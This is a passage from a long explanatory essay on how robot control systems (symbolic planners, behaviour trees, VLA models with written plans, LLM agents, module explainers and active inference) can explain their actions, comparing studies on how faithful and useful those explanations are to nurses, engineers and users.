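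Unreliable movements alone don't explain the four-block result, since 0.87¹⁵ is still about 12%. The first block should go to the middle platform in this game, but both versions of π0 moved it to the right, as in the three-block games they had been trained on. One version did this even though its instructions named the middle platform. The block landed on the middle platform only when the gripper accidentally dropped it while passing. The written plan was correct, but it would have misled anyone who took it as an explanation of what the arm did.

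The puzzle also suits a planner unusually well, because it has fixed rules and few objects, and every fact that matters is either true or false. π0 dates from 2024 and has several successors, which might do better. Its training script applied a conversion that the data didn't need, although the researchers report that the trends stayed the same without it. The number of trials is slightly unclear, because the paper gives 50 episodes per figure and 95% of 50 isn't a whole number.

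Nobody in this study asked either system for an explanation or tested whether people understood one. The results favor planners on reliability and energy use for tasks with strict rules. Planners are also easier to explain because of how they work, but the experiment didn't measure this.

### Where the explanation stops

In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*, Lorang, Lu and colleagues describe how this planner gets its rules. People demonstrate single skills and label each one. They also compare pictures taken before and after each demonstration, and mark which situations are the same. This produces a graph with situations as nodes and skills as the links between them. A solver then looks for the simplest set of facts and operators that reproduces the graph.

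The method assumes that the graph is complete and correct. If someone matched two pictures wrongly, the solver could learn a wrong rule, and every explanation based on that rule would repeat the mistake. The learned facts also lack names chosen by people, so an engineer may have to work out what a fact stands for before a nurse could understand it.

The software divides each operator's move into reaching for the block, gripping it, reaching for the destination and letting go. Each step has its own diffusion policy, which receives the positions of only the objects that the operator changes. When the arm takes block 1 off block 2 and puts it on a platform, the policy receives the positions of block 1 and the platform, relative to the gripper. An engineer can therefore rule out block 2's position as a cause of the arm's path just from the design, which isn't possible with a VLA. But without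 block 2's position, the policy can't steer the arm round it.

"Block 1 had to make room for block 2" explains the move, but not why the gripper approached from the left or held the block near a corner. The diffusion policy makes those choices and, like a VLA, it has no list of rejected grips. If the robot that took the white cup had used such a planner, its log could show that the detector had labelled the white cup as the blue one, but not why the gripper took the cup by its rim.

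### Behaviour trees

A general model can also write the plan. When Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the start and the goal, it wrote an optimal plan in 42 of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the other eight. Two much smaller models never wrote a valid plan.

In *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*, Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write behaviour trees, which also specify what the robot should do when a step fails. While the robot works, its software repeatedly runs through the tree from the top. The branches end in actions, such as "close gripper", and conditions, such as "object in gripper". Each reports success, failure or, for an action, that it is still running. A sequence node goes through its branches in order and stops at the first one that hasn't succeeded. A selector node tries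 its branches in order until one succeeds or is still running, so later branches can serve as fallbacks.

In a tree for stacking a yellow block on a blue one, a selector first checks whether the gripper already holds something. If not, the arm moves above the yellow block, lowers, closes the gripper and lifts. It then moves above the blue block, lowers until it detects contact and opens the gripper. The active branch shows what the robot is doing and which check led to that action.

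The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter vision-language model on 10,000 simulated scenes, with example trees generated by Gemini 3 Flash. The model wrote working trees for all 20 new test requests, using photographs of real scenes, and the trees ran on two makes of robot arm. The test requests resembled those in training, and separate software supplied the positions of the objects. The model takes about a minute to write a tree, which the robot then runs without the model.

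The model made mistakes on unfamiliar requests. When asked to switch the positions of two cylinders, it wrote a tree that put the green one where the yellow one already stood. For a suction gripper, it wrote a tree that turned on the suction before the arm had left its resting position. A person could have spotted both errors by reading the trees before anything moved, which isn't possible with the 900 numbers of an action chunk. Adami and colleagues did check the trees by hand. However, the tree doesn't show why the model misunderstood "switch".

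When the researchers asked for a black object that wasn't there, the model invented the label "black_cylinder_0" and wrote a tree for it. They argue that this is safe because the check on the object's position will fail and the tree will stop. But in their example tree, the same check also fails whenever the arm hasn't arrived yet. The tree probably stops because the movement command has no position to aim for, and that protection would disappear if the vision software gave another object that label.

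### A written plan in front of a VLA

*NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the VLA and adds a short plan. Fixed grammar rules split the instruction "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it" into the steps of picking up the bowl, placing it in the drawer and closing the drawer. The VLA receives the original instruction and the current step.

The software moves to the next step only when a small neural classifier labels the current one complete. If the step involves grasping, it must also satisfy a written rule. For a pick, the last command must have closed the gripper, and the fingers must still be apart, which suggests that they are holding something. The rule doesn't use the camera images, so an engineer can check it against the log. Steps such as closing a drawer have no rule and depend on the classifier alone.

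On a real robot arm, the plan raised the success rate from 40% to 60%, with 100 trials for each policy. On LIBERO, with five demonstrations per task, the average success rate rose from 71.2% to 76.5%. Part of the gain in simulation came from additional training on the robot's successful attempts, which added 12.4 points on the long tasks.

A display of the current step would be easy for a nurse to read, but it would often be wrong. In simulation, 68.2% of step changes came after the matching event in the scene was complete or within three action chunks before it. Without the gripper rule, the figure was 23.2%. The VLA could also ignore the step it receives, as π0 ignored the middle platform. An engineer could test this by inserting "close the drawer" while the bowl is still on the table and watching what the arm does.

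### Rules learned from play

*SymSkill* (2025) tries to avoid the human effort of labelling transitions and writing grammar rules. It learns facts, operators and movement skills together from recordings that nobody has labelled or cut into steps. In simulation, it carried out 12 single-step kitchen tasks with 85% success. On a real arm, it learned from five minutes of a person freely moving objects around, then performed 12-step tasks.

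In IEEE RAS's *Yifei Simon Shao on SymSkill and Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation*, one of SymSkill's developers explains the method with the example of putting cheese in a cupboard. The cupboard door is always open when someone does this in the recordings, so the software infers that an open door is a precondition. It can then plan to open the door first and give the closed door as the reason for that step.

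This inference relies on what happened to occur together. If a pan had always stood beside the cupboard, the software might learn a rule that the pan has to be there. The robot would then fetch the pan before storing the cheese, and "the cheese can't go in without the pan" would be a faithful explanation of a plan with an unnecessary step. But a person could see the mistake and delete the rule. If a VLA had picked up the same habit, someone would have to move the pan to discover it.

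### Programs written while the robot works

General-purpose AI agents leave a different kind of record. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a real robot arm without training for the task. The model requests camera images, writes and runs its own programs, sends target positions to the arm and checks the result before it continues.

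The agent succeeded in at least 80% of attempts in seven of eight task configurations, which included flipping dice, assembling parts and folding a towel. Programs that a model had written in advance did far worse on the real robot. The better of two such methods built a pyramid of blocks in one of 10 attempts, while the agent built it in all 10. The method's program had worked in all 25 simulated tests, so it probably lacked a way to cope with small surprises.

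The record can connect a movement to its cause quite precisely. In one assembly run, the model wrote a program that fitted a plane to the depth image of a pin in the gripper, estimated where the tip was and calculated a corrected target. The program's result was (0.51325, −0.15820) metres, and the next movement command contained (0.5133, −0.1582). An engineer can read the calculation to see why the arm went there, and can run it again with a different image or pin length to see how the target changes.

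The record doesn't show why the model fitted a plane or picked certain points in a photograph. The model may write down its reasons, but these may not be faithful. The record is also long. Successful runs of the longest assembly task took an average of 37 minutes and 13 million tokens, although much of that was earlier text that the model processed again. A faster version cut this to under 8 minutes and 2.5 million tokens, which is still too much to read to a patient.

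### One explainer for each module

When a robot has separate modules, a person asking about its behavior doesn't know which module is responsible. The question "Why didn't you bring the coffee?" may concern the plan, the route or a person who refused to help. HEXAR, a system by Love and colleagues, gives each module its own explainer and adds a component that selects which one should answer.

They built it for a TIAGo, a wheeled service robot, with five modules. The explainers use different methods:

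| Module | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the request, the plan and any errors |
| Navigation | A language model reads the filtered log, with examples of typical problems |
| Asking a person for help | A causal model finds a change that would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that the robot ran out of time |
| Pizza recommendation | A statistical method finds the ingredient that mattered most |

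If a module has failed or the plan is invalid, the selector picks the explainer for that fault. Otherwise, a language model chooses one based on the question.

For the test, the researchers set up 20 situations with the real robot, for example by putting obstacles in its way or plugging it into its charger. They varied the task and the wording of the question, which gave 180 explanations per method. The comparison systems used the same language model and the same information.

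| Method | Contained the true cause | Contained something false | True cause and nothing false | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All explainers answer, a language model combines them | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |

Extra information made explanations worse when it was unrelated to the fault. In one case, the robot couldn't move because it was charging, and HEXAR gave that reason. The system that combined all the answers gave the same reason but incorrectly added that the plan was wrong because it left out the kitchen.

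Three of the paper's authors graded the explanations without knowing which system had written them, and they almost always agreed. No users took part in the evaluation. The language model was small enough for a consumer graphics card, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes with the full logs. Only two of the 20 situations involved a robot that was working normally, so the results mostly concern failures. The selector's rule also favors failures, so if navigation has failed and the user asks about the pizza, the answer will be about navigation.

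HEXAR depends on the boundaries between modules. If the hospital replaced them all with one VLA, the selector would have nothing to select from.

### When the explanation goes beyond the log

*Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents* (Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues, 2024) also has a language model explain a robot's navigation from its log, but adds a way to detect tampering with the log. A recorder on the robot stores its messages and regularly writes a digital fingerprint of them to a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to change afterwards. If someone edits the log after a collision, it no longer matches the stored fingerprints. Other software removes repetitive and irrelevant messages, and the language model uses the rest to answer questions such as why the robot changed its route or gave up on a destination.

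The fingerprints protect the log, but not the text that the model writes from it. An investigator could verify every message in the log and still read a claim that none of them supports, such as the planning error that the charging robot never made. The filter can also cause errors, because it may remove a message that looks routine but turns out to matter.

Developers can reduce the risk by attaching log entries to each sentence so that readers can check the sentence against them. Fixed sentences, like the one HEXAR uses for speech, are even safer when there are only a few possible causes. Neither method helps with reasons missing from the log, such as the costs of rejected routes.

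### Building robots to be explainable

In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues write that generative AI techniques "are, and will remain, unexplainable". They object that much research on explainable AI justifies decisions after the fact, in ways that may not reflect how the system made them. They would use written knowledge for any reasoning that people need to understand, and machine learning for tasks such as controlling motors.

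In their demonstration, a simulated drone and a ground vehicle search a flat for a man's lost keys. The preconditions of the vehicle's search plan are that it knows what the object is, what it looks like and where its owner last saw it. It knows only the first, so it asks about the other two. On-screen panels show its interpretation of the request, its list of tasks and its reasoning, so a user can see why it is asking.

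The prediction that generative AI will remain unexplainable is too sweeping. Researchers have changed which object π0.5 picks up by editing its activations, and have shown that Alpamayo's written reasons can affect its driving. But these methods require expert work for each question, while the search robot's reasons are available as soon as someone asks. Nirenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their panels don't explain how the robots move or how they search a room, and consider it pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm. That is reasonable for questions about how a robot keeps its balance, but an explanation of the arm's movement would be useful if it dropped soup on the floor.

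The main objection to building everything on symbols is that symbols cover less of the world than large models do. SymSkill describes a scene mostly by where objects are relative to each other, which its developer calls "an aggressive simplification of the world" in the interview with IEEE RAS. It also needs rigid objects that it can track. It isn't obvious which facts would describe a half-folded towel, yet GPT-6 Astra folded a towel correctly in all five attempts when it could make the folds one after another. Someone building a planner for a hospital ward would have to foresee spilled water, tangled cables and visitors' bags, or find a way for the robot to learn about them.

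One advantage of planners is that a missing rule is sometimes easy to notice, because the planner finds no plan and the robot stops. This happens only when the planner can't reach the goal without that rule. A planner with no rule about wet floors will send the robot through a puddle if that route is the shortest, and will give the route's length as the reason for choosing it.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A hospital's corridors rarely change, and a short list of facts covers most of what a route depends on, so the delivery robot loses little by keeping its planner for routes. Duggan and colleagues recommend the same approach for industrial assembly, where the procedure is fixed. Cups, bags and blankets vary far more, and a learned policy will probably handle them better. A robot that combined a planner with a learned policy could tell the nurse why it came through the side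 passage and show the patient which object it had identified as the blue cup. An engineer would still have to experiment on the learned policy to find out why the robot gripped that object by the rim.

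## Active inference and explicit probabilistic models

A symbolic planner treats each fact as true or false, but a robot that has to fetch juice may not know where the juice is. Active inference, a method that grew out of a theory of how brains work, represents this uncertainty with probabilities. The robot's software assigns a probability to each possibility, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and uses them to score plans and pick the one with the best score. An engineer can look up the probabilities and scores, so the robot's stated reasons can come from the same numbers as its decision.

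### Looking for the juice

Suppose a patient asks the delivery robot for apple juice, which is in either the fridge or the cupboard of the ward kitchen. The robot's model contains hidden states, which are facts the robot can't observe directly, such as the location of the juice. It also contains observations, such as whether the camera software detects the juice once a door is open, and specifies the probability of each observation in each state.

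In this invented example, the cupboard is tidy, so the robot always detects juice that is there. The fridge light is broken, so when juice is in the fridge, the robot detects it only 75% of the time. The robot never detects juice that isn't there.

Researchers call the probabilities of the hidden states the robot's beliefs. The robot starts with a belief of 0.6 for the fridge and 0.4 for the cupboard, and updates them by Bayes' rule:

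p(s | o) = p(o | s) · p(s) / p(o)

Here, s is a state and o is an observation. If the robot opens the fridge and detects nothing, its belief that the juice is in the fridge falls to 0.25 · 0.6 / (0.25 · 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.27. If it opens the cupboard and detects nothing, that belief rises to 1.

Larger models make this calculation impossible. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of 80 unknown quantities with ten possible values each, which would require a sum over 10⁸⁰ terms. The software therefore searches a simpler family of distributions for a good approximation by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. A faithful explanation has to report these approximate beliefs, because the decision depends on them.

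### Scoring the two plans

Each plan gets a score called expected free energy, and lower is better. *Active inference* papers write it in several ways. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) describes it as risk plus ambiguity:

G = Σ_o q(o) · ln( q(o) / p(o) ) + Σ_s q(s) · H(s)

The first sum is the risk, which measures how far the expected observations lie from the preferred ones. Here q(o) is the probability of an observation if the robot follows the plan, and p(o) is the robot's preference for that observation, written as a probability. The second sum is the ambiguity, which measures how uninformative the observations are likely to be. It weights H(s), the uncertainty about what the robot would observe in state s, by the belief q(s). H(s) is 0 if the state determines the observation.

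Suppose an engineer has set the preference to 0.9 for detecting the juice and 0.1 for not detecting it. The robot would detect it in the fridge with a probability of 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45, so for the fridge

risk = 0.45 · ln(0.45 / 0.9) + 0.55 · ln(0.55 / 0.1) = 0.626

ambiguity = 0.6 · 0.562 = 0.337

where 0.562 is the uncertainty of an observation with odds of 75 to 25. The same calculation for the cupboard completes the table.

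| | Fridge | Cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detecting the juice | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Risk | 0.626 | 0.751 |
| Ambiguity | 0.337 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.963 | 0.751 |

The robot opens the cupboard, although the juice is probably in the fridge and the robot is slightly more likely to detect it there.

### What the robot could tell the nurse

A nurse might ask why the robot didn't try the fridge first. The fridge scores 0.125 better on risk but 0.337 worse on ambiguity, so it is 0.212 worse overall. In words, the explanation is "the juice is more likely to be in the fridge, but I could miss it in there". The model includes the 75% detection rate but not the broken light, so a person has to connect the two.

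Rearranging the score gives another correct answer, which is that an empty cupboard would show where the juice is, while a fridge that looks empty would not. Both answers are faithful because they come from the same sum, but the nurse may find this one easier to follow.

The counterfactuals are easy to compute. The robot would start at the fridge if the light worked and detection were perfect, which would give the fridge a score of 0.311, or if the belief were 0.7 instead of 0.6. An engineer can check either counterfactual by overwriting the relevant number, just as one can overwrite a value in a concept layer.

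The robot's choice also depends on the engineer's settings. Raising the preference for detecting the juice from 0.9 to 0.999 would send the robot to the fridge, because finding the juice at the first attempt would then count for more than settling the question. In de Vries's account, the probability of a plan is proportional to e^(−G), which gives the cupboard 55% and the fridge 45%. Engineers can have the robot take the more probable plan or draw one at random using these probabilities. If it draws at random, the scores explain why the cupboard was more likely but not why the robot went there this time.

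According to *Active Inference* (2026), unexpected behaviour in an active inference agent comes from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, and never from the decision rule. An engineer can therefore start by checking those three. In practice, unexpected behaviour can also come from a poor approximation or from a list of plans that leaves out the best one, such as asking the nurse.

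Explaining a robot's decisions in terms of beliefs and preferences can also mislead. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* argues that a broad class of reinforcement learning agents behave exactly like active inference agents with some implicit model. Someone could therefore explain such an agent's behavior by citing beliefs that its software never computes, and the explanation would be plausible but not faithful.

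### The VERSES household robot

VERSES, a company in Los Angeles, sells active inference technology. Its web page *Active Inference Research* lists its papers beside press releases, including one announcing a win over software from Google DeepMind. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's test of active inference on a simulated household robot with wheels and one arm.

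The software is a hierarchy in which each level sets goals for the one below. The top level holds beliefs about whether the robot is at the pick-up location, the drop-off location or elsewhere, and whether the object is in the gripper. It uses these beliefs to choose skills such as "pick" and "move". If an attempt fails, a model below it switches to another direction of approach. At the bottom, a controller moves the wheels and arm together to reduce the difference between the robot's estimated position and its goal. The exception is navigation, where a classical search algorithm plans the routes.

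The log of such a robot could be used to answer some questions about movement that a VLA's can't. If someone asks why the arm came at the bowl from a different side, the answer may be that the previous approach failed. The log couldn't be used to explain why the gripper held the bowl by its rim, because the simulator simply attaches the nearest object within 15 centimetres to the gripper.

The researchers specified a lot by hand. Each skill is a fixed sequence of goals, with parameters they tuned over a handful of trial runs. They also gave the robot a floor map, the positions of the objects and the state of the drawers and fridges. The robot therefore never had to decide whether to look in the fridge or the cupboard, and expected free energy would be most useful for explaining that kind of decision.

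The comparison system used deep reinforcement learning, and its developers had trained seven skills for 100 million steps each. The table gives the share of runs that completed the whole task.

| Task | VERSES | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Move five objects to new places | 72.5% | 71% |
| Take two items out of an open fridge and put one in | 77% | 64% |
| Take a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge, and set them on a table | 50% | 29% |
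| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The results show that a largely hand-built system can beat a trained one on these tasks, but not how much active inference contributed. The rival system ran its skills in a fixed order without reacting to failures, so some of the gap may come from the VERSES robot's second attempts, which a simpler program could also make. Pezzato and colleagues didn't test any explanations.

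### A game player with readable parts

*AXIOM* (2025) presents a VERSES system that learns more of its model by itself. It plays simple video games with moving single-coloured shapes, rather than performing robot tasks. It divides each picture into objects and stores their positions, colours and shapes. It also learns a set of typical motions, such as falling or bouncing, and where on the screen to expect rewards and punishments.

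An engineer can plot the software's predictions. In one game, the plot marks an area at the bottom of the screen where the software predicts a punishment if the player misses the ball. Other plots show the path it predicts for each object under a promising sequence of actions. An explanation such as "It moved left because it predicted that the ball would otherwise land here" would refer to quantities that the software used.

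One test suggests that these parts affect how the software plays. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, the software treated them as new types of object, and its score dipped while it relearned how they moved. Because colour and shape are separate quantities in the model, the researchers could have it identify objects by shape alone, which restored the score. Fixing a VLA that had confused an object with its colour would be much harder.

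The games suit this design because every object is a patch of one colour. The researchers also built in basic assumptions about objects and how they interact. Nobody has shown that the same readable parts could describe the transparent bottles, half-hidden cups and towels in a kitchen.

### Can the agent report its own beliefs?

Albarracin, Hipólito and five colleagues, who all list VERSES as an affiliation, make the strongest claims for the approach in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023). They argue that using an explicit model "dissolves the explainability problem", because its factors have labels and anyone familiar with such models can see what each one contributes.

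The paper also proposes an agent that reports on itself. One level of its model would choose actions. A second level would treat the first level's beliefs as data and infer, for example, how certain they are, and a third would track what the agent is attending to. A large language model would then put the result into words. The paper contains no experiment, but it cites an earlier simulated agent that reported its emotional states.

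In the juice example, the upper levels could let the robot report that it was unsure about the fridge. But the language model could add things that the robot's beliefs don't support, as language models did when they explained robots' logs. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) found that language models' explanations of an active inference agent managing an electricity supply were fluent but often wrong.

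Fixed sentences avoid much of this risk. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports a test of such sentences on 220 people. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model with hidden states, observations and beliefs, like the one for the juice. The robot in the study scored its options by expected reward instead of expected free energy.

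The participants searched buildings in an online simulation while the robot scanned ahead for threats. They could put on protective gear, which took time, or trust the robot and go straight in. Some saw only the robot's assessment that a building was safe. Others also saw a sentence filled in from the model, such as "I am 67% confident about this assessment", or a list of what the sensors had detected. Half the robots had a faulty camera that missed gunmen.

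The explanations improved transparency, trust and the team's performance. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) adds that better explanations were associated with better decisions when people worked with the faulty robot. This is more useful than a rise in trust alone, because people who rely on a faulty robot need to know when to ignore it. A list of readings could help them notice that the mistakes always involved the camera.

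These results concern a verdict about a building in a simulation where threats and sensors had predefined names. Nobody appears to have tested reports from a robot that runs on active inference with people.

Explicit models can also be used to explain why a robot behaves one way rather than another over many steps. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) compares the expected outcomes of the robot's behaviour with those of the alternative, and demonstrates the method in two search-and-rescue case studies.

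### Who chooses the variables

An engineer gave the robot's model only two possible locations for the juice, the fridge and the cupboard. If another patient has already drunk it, the robot will find the cupboard empty and become certain that the juice is in the fridge. If the robot then says "I am 100% confident", it will be accurately reporting a false belief. A planner with a missing rule sometimes stops because it finds no plan, but here the missing possibility makes the robot more certain.

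The probabilities can be out of date too. If someone replaces the fridge light and nobody updates the detection rate, the robot will keep going to the cupboard and giving the risk of missing the juice as its reason. An engineer who reads this explanation can correct the number, but the nurse cannot tell that it is wrong.

These robots often still use a neural network for perception, so the log can show which detection changed a belief but, as with a symbolic planner, not why the detector made a mistake.

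Even accurate numbers have to be translated into terms people can understand. *Is It My looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) describes the quantitative reasoning of such models as typically opaque to people, and more so when the robot can learn. The juice example has only one hidden state with two values. With dozens of uncertain facts and plans of many steps, someone would have to choose which terms to mention, much as a route planner's explanation leaves out factors that both routes share.

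### Robots that learn their hidden states

Evidence from physical robots outside VERSES is limited. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025), itself a real-world navigation study, notes that most active inference experiments remain in simulation. De Vries makes an engineering case for active inference but does not compare it with other methods. *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten, 2025) reports that its agent reached its destination later than a classical controller did, but with a better model of how the robot moves. Someone watching might need to be told that the robot was slow because its model of its own movements was uncertain.

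In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) of Keio University tested a real arm that moved balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and opened and closed the pot's lid. Deep active inference succeeded in 70.7% of 164 attempts, compared with 24.4% for a diffusion policy. On a simulated benchmark it was only slightly ahead, at 37.5% against 34.8%, and the arm never managed to switch a light bulb on or off.

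In this deep version of active inference, neural networks learn the hidden states and a set of 64 movement patterns from demonstrations. For each pattern, the software predicts the hidden state that would follow and what the camera would then show. It scores every pattern and carries out the one with the lowest score. The robot therefore has a score for each option it rejected, which a VLA lacks, and an engineer can look at the predicted image for each option.

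The pictures helped to explain failures. Most came from wrong predictions, such as when the arm gripped nothing but the software still predicted that the ball would arrive in the right place. One prediction showed two red balls although the table held only a blue one. The training data included no example of that movement with an empty pot, which probably explains the error.

The reasons behind the scores are harder to understand. Each score combines two measures: how closely the predicted picture matches a picture of the goal, and how much the robot would learn. In one test, the blue ball was in the pan and the lid was closed, so a red ball might have been in the pot. The robot moved the blue ball to its goal with one setting and opened the lid with another.

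A person would say that the robot opened the lid to see what was inside. The software selected this action because it would reduce uncertainty about learned states that have no names. The software doesn't contain the statement "there may be a red ball in the pot", so an engineer would need probes or similar methods to find out what the uncertainty was about. The researchers chose by hand the number that decided between the two actions, and made it a million times larger in the first case than in the second. An explanation that mentioned only curiosity about the pot would leave out this setting.

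### Explaining with predicted pictures

World models, which are networks that predict how the world will change, can also help with explanation outside active inference. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained one to run backwards. A user names the action they expected, and the model generates a picture of what the scene should have looked like before the agent acted for it to take that action.

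In one study, 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional game because someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and one group also saw a generated picture for each snapshot. That group identified the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the others and about 6% expected from guessing. The group with the pictures took no longer to answer and reported less mental effort.

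This is good evidence that people can use such pictures to find a fault, but it is a favourable case. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent on a single unchanging layout, so a picture of what the agent expected closely resembled that layout. Participants could compare the two, but a robot trained in thousands of kitchens has no single layout to show.

The method would still suit the arm that dropped the soup on the floor. A generated picture might show the basket five centimetres further right, where it stood in training. The onlooker could put the basket back there and see whether the soup landed in it. The picture alone wouldn't explain why the policy depended on that position.

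A forecast can explain a decision only if it affects that decision. In Fujii and Murata's robot, the predicted picture goes into the score used to choose a movement, so a different forecast can lead to a different movement. For a world action model such as GR00T 2, an engineer would have to test whether the forecast affects the movement by changing the forecast while keeping the camera images the same.
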